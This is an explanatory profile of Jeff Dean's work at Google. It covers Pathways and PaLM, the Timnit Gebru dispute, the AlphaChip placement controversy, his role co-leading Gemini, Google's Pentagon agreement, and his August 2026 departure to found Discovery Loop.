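Programs that share chips can also block each other forever. Suppose programs P and Q each need chips 1 and 2 at the same time. If chip 1 starts P while chip 2 starts Q, neither program can finish, because each needs the other's chip and a TPU can't interrupt a calculation. Pathways prevents this with a scheduler for each group of chips, which puts all the programs in the same order on every chip.

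In tests on up to 2,048 TPUs, Barham and colleagues found that Pathways could match JAX's performance and keep the chips busy nearly 100% of the time. At the largest size, each calculation had to last at least 35 milliseconds to hide the central controller's overhead, but training steps for large models take much longer. A language model with 11 billion parameters trained at 84,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on both systems.

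Pathways also worked across separate groups of chips. A model with 3 billion parameters trained equally fast on one group of 128 TPU cores and on four groups of 32. A model with 136 billion parameters trained on two groups of 1,024 cores at about 97% of its speed on a single group of 2,048, although the two groups had to exchange about a terabyte of data.

The paper lists its 16 authors alphabetically, so the best evidence of Dean's contribution is still his own statement that he was one of the original designers.

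### PaLM and what later models adopted

Google tested the software at a much larger scale with PaLM, a language model it announced in April 2022. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues trained its 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, using 6,144 TPUs in two pods. Each pod held a full copy of the model and processed half of every batch. The pods then exchanged their derivatives and made the same update, so, unlike DistBelief's copies, neither worked with stale parameters. Two pods trained the model about 1.95 times as fast as one.

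PaLM's developers reported an efficiency of 46.2%, which is the useful arithmetic done in training as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. It is not comparable with the figure of nearly 100% for Pathways, which measured how much of the time the chips were busy. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 3.24 trillion per token for PaLM. At 238,300 tokens a second, this comes to 0.77 quintillion operations a second, about 46% of the 1.69 quintillion that the 6,144 chips could in theory do. By the same measure, the developers calculated 21.3% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 32.5% for DeepMind's Gopher.

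The error jumped suddenly about 20 times during training. Each time, the team went back to a version of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data.

PaLM tested only part of Dean's plan. One model could do many tasks, and it beat the best earlier results on 28 of 29 English language tests when given only a few examples of each task. But PaLM worked only with text and was dense, meaning that it used the whole network for every input. Gemini later accepted images and sound too, and in 2024 Google adopted mixture of experts for Gemini 1.5, which uses only part of the network for each input. Dean told Patel in 2025 that he still hoped for a less regular network, with parts that needed very different amounts of computation and that separate teams could improve independently.

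### Timnit Gebru's exit

Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team in Dean's division. In 2020 she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. They argued that training ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, and that the resulting harm fell mostly on people who benefited least. They also argued that the models absorbed prejudices from web text collected in quantities too large to check, and that they could easily mislead people because they produced fluent text without understanding it. They recommended weighing the energy use and these risks before building a model, and choosing its training data more carefully.

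Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. In an email that he later made public, Dean said the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. He said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her the names of everyone who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Dean wrote that Google had accepted her resignation.

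Gebru said that Google had fired her. By her account, a manager announced the decision about the paper without giving her a proper chance to discuss the criticism. She had offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained how it had reached the decision. Otherwise, she would discuss a leaving date after her vacation. Google cut off her access at once. It also objected to an email in which she had criticized its diversity efforts and urged colleagues to stop working on them.

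The two sides agree on much of what happened. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving but had not given a date, and Google chose to end her employment immediately. Calling this a "resignation" is therefore misleading.

The account of the review is also open to question. Members of Gebru's team said that many papers went through review just before their deadlines. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of their literature review.

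Dean's criticism of the science was partly right. *Stochastic Parrots* cited an outside estimate that one automated search for a network design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and other colleagues calculated that the actual search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. But they used information from inside Google that the outside researchers did not have, and their calculation did not address the paper's arguments about training data and misleading text.

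Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company signed a protest letter. In December 2020 Pichai apologized for the way the episode had made some employees doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak in charge of its work on responsible AI. Dean announced that Google would adopt new procedures for sensitive departures, add staff to work on retaining employees, and tie executives' evaluations to diversity goals. Google also promised clearer rules for publishing research. Dean expressed regret about the effect on colleagues. Google did not publish the findings of its review.

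On the day of Dean's announcement, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, resigned that spring.

### The dispute over chip placement

Dean's other major dispute was about a claim in chip design. A chip contains large blocks, called macros, among a much larger number of tiny cells. Engineers have to position the macros so that the wires are short and don't crowd together. In *Nature* in June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie, Dean and their colleagues reported that a neural network could do this in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on all key measures. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

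The network learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries something, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to score higher. It places the macros on a grid one at a time. Other software then places the cells in groups and computes a cost:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

A lower cost gives the network a higher score. This formula is a quick substitute for the full design process, which would show the layout's actual speed and power use.

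Satrajit Chatterjee and other Google researchers disputed the claim in a paper arguing that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, did better. This method makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts many changes for the worse at first, then gradually fewer. A Google committee rejected the paper. Android Police's *Google fires another researcher as it confronts challenges with AI* reported that the researchers asked to take the matter to Alphabet's board, and that Google fired Chatterjee shortly afterwards. Google said that it had cause to dismiss him and that the paper did not meet its standards.

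Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, then tried to reproduce the method and presented unfavorable results at a conference in 2023. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, drew on those results and the rejected Google paper in a broader critique. *Nature* opened an investigation that September.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had not run their method properly. In particular, the team had left out pre-training, in which the network trains on other chip blocks before placing a new one. They compared this to judging a Go program that had never been trained on a game of Go. They also pointed out that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the rejected paper, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

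The San Diego team answered with a much larger study. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, first posted their work in 2023, and a journal accepted the expanded version in December 2025. It addressed the main objections directly:

| Objection | First attempt | Updated study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Used Google's own pre-trained network |
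| Too few programs gathering experience (*Nature* had 512) | 26 | 256 |
| Training ended too early | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds |
| Outdated chip processes | 45 and 12 nanometers | Added 7 nanometers |

The team still used eight GPUs instead of 16, but cited a 2022 paper by Google researchers to argue that this would not affect the quality of the layouts. On the only test block that Google has made public, it got these results:

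| Method | Estimated wire length | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 939 mm | 0.761 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 804 mm | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| Commercial software from Cadence | 745 mm | 0.946 | About 1 minute |
| Human expert | 931 mm | 1.126 | Not given |

AlphaChip's cost here was lower than the 0.787 Google had published for this block, which suggests that the team ran it correctly. In nine further tests, simulated annealing had a lower cost than AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven, although AlphaChip often did better on timing. For one large design, AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours and simulated annealing used 896. Pre-training did not clearly speed up AlphaChip on smaller blocks, but it let AlphaChip handle a block with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed.

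Cadence's software produced the shortest wires despite scoring worse than AlphaChip on the cost formula, so the formula is an imperfect guide. Cheng and colleagues found that its scores were only weakly related to the quality of the finished design. Goldie and colleagues had already answered this criticism of the first study, arguing that language models also train on an imperfect signal, the next word, and still become useful.

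Google's strongest evidence is that it uses the method in its own chips. AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one TPU generation, 15 in another and 25 in the next. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, it beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. But the TPU blocks are secret, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. MediaTek, a chip company, has also built on the method. Production use shows that the layouts were good enough for an important product, but it doesn't show that they were better than the best alternative.

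*Nature* ended its investigation in April 2024 and published an addendum that September, leaving the original paper in place. Goldie and colleagues took this as complete vindication, while Markov said the main concerns remained unanswered, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Another team at Google had reproduced the results, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. The evidence now favors the critics about how well the method performs on public test blocks, but it does not support the accusations of fraud. Goldie and colleagues quoted a court declaration in which a Google investigator stated that the employee who had raised that suspicion said he had no evidence for it.

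### Google's caution about chatbots

Google had capable chatbots well before ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but released neither to the general public. Shazeer, who had worked on both, left in 2021 to start a chatbot company. From August 2022 Google let small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a staff meeting two weeks later, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Dean said Google had similar models but had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", because people trusted its search engine to give correct answers. A chatbot that wasn't sure of something, he said, might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs. He added that Google wanted to put such models into products where people would use them directly, instead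 of behind the scenes.

This concern was reasonable, but Google also had commercial reasons to hesitate. A chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results and left less obvious room for advertisements. Waiting also became risky once ChatGPT had attracted millions of users.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for Bard included the chatbot's false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became widely known. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain six weeks later.

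## 2023 to mid-2026: chief scientist and co-lead of Gemini

By early 2023 several teams at Google were training large AI models separately. Brain had language models, other groups in Brain and Google Research were working on models that handled images, and DeepMind had Chinchilla, a language model, and Flamingo, an image-and-text model. Dean told Latent Space that he wrote a one-page memo calling this stupid, because it split up Google's computing power, its best people and their ideas. He proposed a single effort to train one model that would be good at everything and handle several kinds of input from the start.

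Doubling the size of a dense model roughly quadruples the computation needed to train it, so four teams with a quarter of the chips each can train models only about half as large as one team could train in the same time with all of them. Dean said he somewhat agreed when the host of Latent Space raised a former OpenAI and Google manager's view that OpenAI had bet everything on one project while Google gave every researcher a quota of computing power.

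Dean also chose the name Gemini. It is Latin for "twins", which suited two laboratories combining, and NASA's Gemini program had been a step toward the Moon landings.

This is Dean's own account, and Google had not published the memo when he retold the story in May 2026. By then he remembered the memo as half a page, according to a transcript of an interview with Gemini's leaders by The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. The leaders from DeepMind who sat beside him didn't dispute his account. In his April 2023 note to staff on the merger, Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and James Manyika had been coordinating their work for months. He gave similar reasons for the merger: speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions.

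### What the chief scientist controlled

The merger put Hassabis in charge of the people who would build Gemini. As chief scientist, Dean reported directly to Pichai, but the announcements gave him no authority over the staff or budget of Google DeepMind or Google Research.

| Person | Responsibility after the merger |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Running Google DeepMind |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Leading Google DeepMind's research managers and its new scientific board |
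| James Manyika | Running Google Research |
| Jeff Dean | Helping to set research direction for both units and heading selected technical projects |

Zoubin Ghahramani, who had been leading Brain, now reported to Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran. The scientific board was supposed to oversee the new unit's research. Dean was one of five people who chose the board's members, but he did not lead it.

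In October 2024 Hassabis also gained control of Gemini's main consumer product, the Gemini app, when the team behind it joined Google DeepMind. Pichai (2024) explained in *The AI opportunity* that the move would let developers act on users' feedback faster.

Dean's influence over Gemini therefore came mostly from his other job, as one of its technical co-leads, and from his standing with colleagues.

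### Gemini's technical co-leads

Dean and Oriol Vinyals led Gemini's technical work from the start. Before the merger, Vinyals had led some of DeepMind's work on general-purpose models, while Dean had helped steer Pathways, PaLM and PaLM 2. In August 2024 Google added Noam Shazeer as a third co-lead, according to The Star's *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (2024). Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer and a team of researchers from his chatbot company, Character.AI.

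Dean had helped recruit both of his Gemini co-leads years earlier. For about three years, he screened every engineering résumé Google received. He phoned Shazeer in 2000 and Vinyals around 2012 to persuade them to accept their offers. He and Shazeer then shared an office for three and a half years. Vinyals recalled sitting at Dean's desk while Dean wrote the code for their first distillation experiments.

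Dean had met Kavukcuoglu when Google was considering buying DeepMind. After a day of talks in London, Dean asked to see the company's code, and Kavukcuoglu went through it with him file by file.

By May 2026 the leaders had divided the work. Dean said he was spending much of his time on future hardware for inference (running trained models). Kavukcuoglu said Shazeer was focusing on models and Vinyals on agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Kavukcuoglu was responsible for Gemini's overall direction and for getting it into Google's products.

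They settled most technical questions by experiment. Dean told Patel that researchers should test many ideas at about a thousandth of full scale, then try the promising ones on larger models. Shazeer pointed out that this doesn't work for the final step, because a team can do only one training run at the largest scale and has to work out afterwards why it went well or badly.

### Several kinds of input

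From its first release in December 2023, Gemini accepted text, images, audio and video, as Dean had proposed in his Pathways plan. Such a model turns every input into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), so the same network can process a sentence and a patch of a photograph. Dean once gave Gemini a video of 18 famous sporting moments and asked for a table with the date and a description of each, which it produced.

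Dean also wanted Gemini to learn from less familiar data, such as genetic sequences, medical scans and the laser measurements that self-driving cars use. He argued that including even a small amount in training helps, because it gives the model some basis for interpreting more of that data later. But any data added displaces other data. Dean told Latent Space that adding much more text in 200 languages could make Gemini worse at a less common programming language like Perl.

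Gemini moved little toward the less regular network Dean had hoped for. The experts in its sparse design all have much the same structure. Kavukcuoglu said in 2026 that Dean had always wanted something more flexible, but that experiments so far had favored the existing design.

### Distillation and the Flash models

Google sells Gemini in several sizes, including the large Pro models and the faster, cheaper Flash models. It uses distillation, the method Dean published with Hinton and Vinyals in 2015, to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one.

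Normally a language model learns from the one word that actually came next in a text. In distillation, it also learns from the probabilities that the large model, or teacher, gives to every possible word. The error to reduce is

error = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + pₙ ln qₙ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the small model's. Suppose the text reads "The cat slept on the", the next word is "sofa", and there are only three possible words:

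| | Sofa | Bed | Moon | Error from the actual word alone | Error from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Small model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Small model B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 1.12 |

Model B assigns a higher probability to cats sleeping on the moon than on a bed. Both models gave the actual word, "sofa", the same probability, so this mistake shows up only in a comparison with the teacher's probabilities. Dean said this extra information makes it worthwhile to go through the same data many times.

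Gemini's developers use one large model as the teacher instead of a group of specialists, with modest changes to the original method. According to Dean, each new Flash model has been at least as good as the previous generation's Pro model. Google therefore needs a strong large model even if most of its customers use the small one.

### Long context

A model's context is the material it can refer to while answering, including the user's question and any accompanying documents. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 could handle a million tokens, enough for several long books or about an hour of video. Dean told Patel that a model's memory of its training data is "squishy", because training combines trillions of tokens into a much smaller number of parameters. But a model can use the exact words of a document in its context. Gemini could learn to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from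 reference material in its context.

Dean wanted to extend this to trillions of tokens, enough for much of the internet or everything a person has written, read and photographed. The standard method can't do this because it compares every token with every other one. A million tokens make about a trillion pairs, and a trillion tokens would make a trillion times as many. Memory is also a problem. At 10 kilobytes per token, a figure Dean mentioned, a million tokens need 10 gigabytes and a trillion need 10 petabytes.

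His proposed solution resembles a search engine. Fast, simple models would pick out perhaps 30,000 relevant documents, better models would narrow these down to about a hundred, and the best model would read only those. One hundred documents of 1,000 tokens each make 10 billion token pairs, which is easily manageable. The user would have the illusion that the model had read everything, but the best model would miss any relevant document that the earlier stages discarded.

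### Training across data centers

Google trained the largest of the first Gemini models on TPUs in more than one data center and used Pathways to coordinate them. It used model parallelism within each large group of chips and data parallelism between groups. Both methods were in Dean's undergraduate thesis, written 33 years earlier.

The copies of the model in different groups had to exchange their derivatives at every step, which required very fast connections between data centers. Google's researchers later developed a method called DiLoCo to reduce this traffic. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, and then the sites combine the total changes to their parameters. If they do this every 500 steps, they exchange data 500 times less often. The copies diverge between exchanges, much as DistBelief's did, so the researchers have to show that this doesn't make the final model worse.

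Dean's documented role in this work was minor. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lists him in its acknowledgments among ten advisors and sponsors, separately from the four leads and eight core contributors. Paul Barham, first author on the Pathways paper, is in the same group.

### Dean's work on inference hardware

Dean's interviews give a clearer idea of what he worked on himself, although they are his own account. He wanted chips and software that would make models respond 20 to 50 times faster. An agent may write 9,000 tokens of reasoning to produce 1,000 tokens of good code. A user would wait 100 seconds for this at 100 tokens a second, but one second at the 10,000 tokens a second Dean hoped for.

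Engineers can use speculative decoding to spend less time moving a large model's parameters to the multipliers. A small model guesses, say, the next eight tokens, and the large model checks them all together. If the large model accepts five, its parameters move once instead of five times.

They can also spread a fairly small model over 16 or 64 chips, so its parameters fit in fast on-chip memory. Google had used the same reasoning in 2001, when it had enough machines to hold its search index in memory.

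Dean also wanted to speed up chip design. He told Patel that about 150 people took 12 to 18 months to design a chip, and that manufacturing took another three to five months. He hoped that a small team using automated search could finish a design in less time than manufacturing took. Designers would then have to predict AI researchers' needs only six to nine months ahead.

### From first place to missed deadlines

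Google caught up with its rivals in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3. The model outperformed all its competitors, and OpenAI declared an internal "code red", as Google had done after the release of ChatGPT. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic soon overtook Gemini, especially in coding and agentic tasks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 takes the lead |
| April 2026 | Anthropic previews Claude Mythos; Google's co-founder Sergey Brin tells hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster |
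| May 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.5 Flash and promises 3.5 Pro for the following month |
| June 2026 | Google misses the date for 3.5 Pro |
| Mid-July 2026 | Google misses another date |
| Early August 2026 | 3.5 Pro is still in testing |

The best account of this period is Nolan's (2026) investigation for Fortune, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Nolan counted three missed deadlines but identified only the two in the table. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, said that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies. The ranking compared a Flash model with rivals' largest models.

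Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's, Google's business did not depend on having the best model. Hill-Smith thought Google's chips, cloud service and products could make up for a weaker model. By August the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

### Why Gemini fell behind

Nolan spoke to three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee, all anonymous. The engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot. Coding turned out to matter well beyond software companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic built agents for ordinary office work on the same technology.

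Early in 2025 Dean told Patel that Google had further trained a version of Gemini on the company's own code for its engineers to use, and that AI was generating about a quarter of the characters in its new code. The engineers' complaint was that Google's competitors had put much more effort into coding.

Cai reported further reasons from Reuters' sources in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Two said that areas such as coding had too little computing power because it was scarce and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. Four said that Google's bureaucracy slowed its releases. If they are right, the merger had only partly solved the problem in Dean's memo, because Google had one model but its teams were still competing for chips.

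The leaders gave a different impression in the May interview, where Kavukcuoglu could not recall any major disagreement among them. A Google employee was interviewing them on the day of a product launch, so they had good reason to be positive. The anonymous engineers had their own frustrations. One said they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and that people were burning out.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was in testing and that work on the next generation had begun. The spokesperson conceded that Gemini needed to improve at coding and agents, and said teams were focused on this. Google declined to comment on the claims about computing power, disagreements and bureaucracy.

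None of these accounts shows which choices were Dean's. As a technical co-lead he shared responsibility for Gemini's results, including its lead in November, but there is no good evidence that he argued for or against putting more effort into coding.

### Was Dean sidelined?

Some of the power over Gemini moved to Kavukcuoglu. In 2025 Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect as well as DeepMind's chief technology officer, and he moved from London to California. Five of Cai's sources said he had taken over supervising model development more than a year before August 2026. Four said some of DeepMind's leaders had lost influence in the months after his promotion.

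Cai's sources did not name Dean as one of those leaders. One source specified people based in London, and Dean worked in California. Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases.

The claim that Google had sidelined Dean remains unproven. The stronger evidence for it is his reported move out of management in 2023, but he could give up large teams without losing influence, particularly since he then co-led the company's most important technical project. He still held both his posts in June 2026 and was discussing new hardware with the other leaders that spring.

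### Shazeer and Jumper leave

Google lost Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in one week of June 2026. Shazeer had been back for less than two years. Reuters noted in *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI* that many credited him with helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT.

Jumper had led the development of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for it. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic around this time. Their exits hurt DeepMind's scientific reputation, but Shazeer's was the more direct loss for Gemini, leaving Dean and Vinyals as its only technical co-leads.

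Employees told Nolan that rivals were offering a lot of money and that some colleagues wanted shares in AI companies before they went public. Frustration at being behind also contributed to the exits. Google had offered some people large bonuses to stay. Its spokesperson said people regularly move between technology companies. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026) found no sign that the exits had slowed Gemini's growth among users and businesses, although a week would have been too early to tell.

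### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others made similar deals. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

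In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the new agreement. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported their argument that Google could only be sure of not contributing to serious harm if it refused all classified work. In May a group of DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionize.

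Dean had taken a public position on both of Anthropic's limits before Google signed:

- In 2018 he and Hassabis signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which held that machines should never make the decision to kill a person.
- On February 25, 2026, he wrote that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment and has a chilling effect on freedom of expression", in a post that Firstpost reproduced. He also shared the 2018 pledge again. Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic* put the posts within hours of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic.
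- In March he signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, along with dozens of others in the technology industry, according to Field (2026), in *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*.

The brief was the boldest of these three steps, because Google had not taken a side in the lawsuit. All three came before Google's own agreement, so they do not show what Dean said about that agreement inside the company.

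Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who resigned in June over the agreement, has described trying to get Dean's help. Turner first approached him in February about Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies. Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner did so and got no reply. Turner then organized a petition to Dean about military work, which about 250 employees signed, and later asked Dean to sign the brief for Anthropic.

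Dean and Turner had lunch on March 17. Turner had spent vacation days writing 25 pages of proposed contract terms, and suggested that Dean head a new body to review military and surveillance contracts. Pichai could have overruled the body, but Google's AI staff would have learned of any overrulings in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

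Turner believes Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave, and infers from its lack of binding limits that he never made that threat. The inference is plausible but weak, because Dean may have objected and lost, given Google's strong commercial and political reasons to sign. Turner also credits Dean with being the only Google executive to act publicly.

Turner's proposal would have created a formal authority to review contracts, which Dean lacked as chief scientist. He could advise Pichai, speak in public or resign, but the published description of his job gave him no power to block a sale.

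In June, two months after the agreement, Dean told graduates of the University of Washington that "we must intentionally design safeguards and ethical boundaries" so that technology would serve the public and not "a select few", as Bishop reported in *What a longtime Google AI leader told UW computer science students*. Google's agreement was hard to reconcile with the pledge Dean had signed in 2018, because it allowed any lawful use and American law does not ban autonomous weapons. This is not evidence that the Pentagon has used Gemini in such weapons, and because the work is classified, Google's own employees may be unable to find out.

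## The farewell message of August 2026 and the terms of his departure

On the morning of August 5, 2026, Dean sent a farewell letter to colleagues at Google and publicly announced Discovery Loop. He wrote about each in a separate post on X that day.

### The posts and the letter

The posts about the new company were partly a job advertisement. In one that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, Dean wrote, "Our general approach is to automate the experimental loop." He thought the approach would work in many fields of science and engineering, but planned to begin with machine learning. The founders' first tasks were to find office space and hire a team over the next few weeks.

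Dean introduced the letter in a separate post. He wrote that the next day would be his last at Google, and that watching it grow from 25 people to more than 190,000 had been "an amazing journey". The excerpt he made public begins "It has been an absolute pleasure to work with you".

The most detailed account of the letter is a Chinese-language article by QbitAI (量子位), *《置身谷内》！Jeff Dean上顶会自曝离职现场* (2026), which conveys the letter's contents but not Dean's wording. Dean confirmed that he was leaving with Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le to explore, in a smaller setting, how AI and automated tools could speed up research in machine learning, science and engineering. He wrote that Pichai and Alphabet had been understanding and supportive, and that he still thought Google and Gemini were in a very good position. He explained that he was saying goodbye by email because he couldn't speak to everyone individually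 and didn't want colleagues to hear the news second- or third-hand.

The second half of the letter looked back over nearly 27 years, from search, MapReduce and Bigtable to Google Brain, the TPU, TensorFlow and Gemini. Much of it was about smaller things:

- cycling to Monterey for a company event
- a running group he had belonged to
- 18 office moves, or one every year and a half
- the 29 Google offices he had visited on five continents

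In his farewell message, Dean pointed to the 13 Google products that each have more than a billion users, and to what people do with them, such as searching, translating and watching videos. He invited colleagues in Mountain View to come to his desk to say goodbye.

量子位 found no resentment in the letter, and its account does not mention the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro or the Pentagon agreement. People seldom raise such subjects in a farewell letter. Dean also had a practical reason to be gracious, because Google was about to become his investor and supplier of computing power. The letter's warmth therefore reveals little about whether he had disagreed with Google's management.

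### The last two days

At KDD 2026, a data mining conference in Jeju, South Korea, Dean later showed an hour-by-hour timeline of his exit, according to WorldPing's *Tears, explosion of sad emojis*. The times below are from 量子位's account of the timeline.

| Time in California | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, early morning | About 12 people at Google know that Dean is leaving |
| 8:30 a.m. | He tells 139 close colleagues on a video call |
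| 9:00 a.m. | He sends the letter and announces the company |
| 2:30 p.m. | About 1,500 people come to his farewell, in a café that usually holds 300 |
| 7:00 p.m. | Yoga class |
| 8:30 p.m. | Soccer league match |
| 10:30 p.m. | He gets home to 400 internal messages and starts answering them |
| Thursday, 2:30 a.m. | He finishes answering them |
| 6:30 a.m. | He wakes up to 250 more, and about 500 email replies to his letter |
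| 5:20 p.m. | He closes his Google laptop for the last time |
| 11:59:59 p.m. | "Unemployed" |

A second later, by the same timeline, he became co-founder and chief executive of Discovery Loop.

The video call was tearful. Colleagues filled the screen with hearts and sad emojis, and one joked about starting an online collection for him. Dean hurried to answer the internal messages because he would lose them along with his account the next day. He answered the first 400 at an average of one every 36 seconds. The emails were less urgent because he had copied his personal address on the letter and would keep the replies.

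After handing in his badge and laptop, Dean posted a photograph of them with the caption "Turned it in…", according to WorldPing's *Google's 30th employee Jeff Dean shows what he returned*. The laptop, which had TensorFlow and Bigtable stickers on it, was a Chromebook, one of Google's cheaper kinds of computer. Dean kept one computer at home and one at the office because he often ran to and from work, and he thought two MacBooks would cost Google too much.

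On Friday he gave a talk at Stanford that he had agreed to months earlier. He then spent 80 minutes looking at six possible offices for Discovery Loop.

### Why he left

Dean told Wired that the idea for the company had come together only in recent weeks, GeekWire reported. He gave no hint of it in his June speech, but he touched on the same themes, encouraging the graduates to work on "developing tools that accelerate scientific discovery and engineering" and saying that small groups of people could have an enormous impact with software. He had been interested in automating research since at least early 2025, when he described to Patel how a small team might use automated search to design a chip in a few months.

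The founders had no office, which fits with a recent decision. But by the time of the announcement they already had a website, backing from two investment firms and an agreement with Google, so they must have moved quickly once they had the idea.

Dean gave the New York Times a second reason for leaving. He indicated that he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a publicly traded company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Discovery Loop's legal form is meant to protect that freedom. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to act in its shareholders' interests, while those of a public benefit corporation must weigh the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose named in the charter and the interests of other people the company affects.

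This lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of the purpose, but it doesn't oblige them to put the purpose first. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue the directors for neglecting it.

Alphabet had funded science with no obvious product even as a public company. Its DeepMind lab developed AlphaFold and gave away its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. So Dean's second reason makes more sense as a matter of priorities. Google had to assign people and chips to Gemini and its existing products first, while Discovery Loop could devote everything to automating research.

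He may also have wanted to work in a small company again. At one point he had led about 4,400 people at Google, and he told the graduates in June that he "got the itch to join a startup" in 1999. His stated reasons better explain why a small laboratory appealed to him than why he couldn't have built one within Google.

Dean may also have had other motives. Search Engine Roundtable mentioned speculation that the delays to Gemini had played a part, but took no position on it. A founder also owns a share of the new company, which could become very valuable. Neither motive would contradict the reasons Dean gave.

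### The terms with Google

Pichai wrote in his August 5 memo that Google would be a founding investor in the new company and its cloud partner, and that the two companies would "collaborate on a research framework for ML systems and related infrastructure advances".

He did not say how much Google was investing or what share of the company it would own. As an investor, Google will profit if Discovery Loop succeeds. It had little power to stop the founders, because California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. Shazeer and Jumper had gone to direct competitors in June, so a stake in the four men's next project was a comparatively good outcome for Google.

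Google will be Discovery Loop's cloud partner and will supply it with computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire. This is valuable to a company that plans to run thousands of experiments at once, especially as Google doesn't have enough chips to meet demand. If Discovery Loop pays for the computing, some of Google's investment will return to Google as revenue, but the published terms don't include a price.

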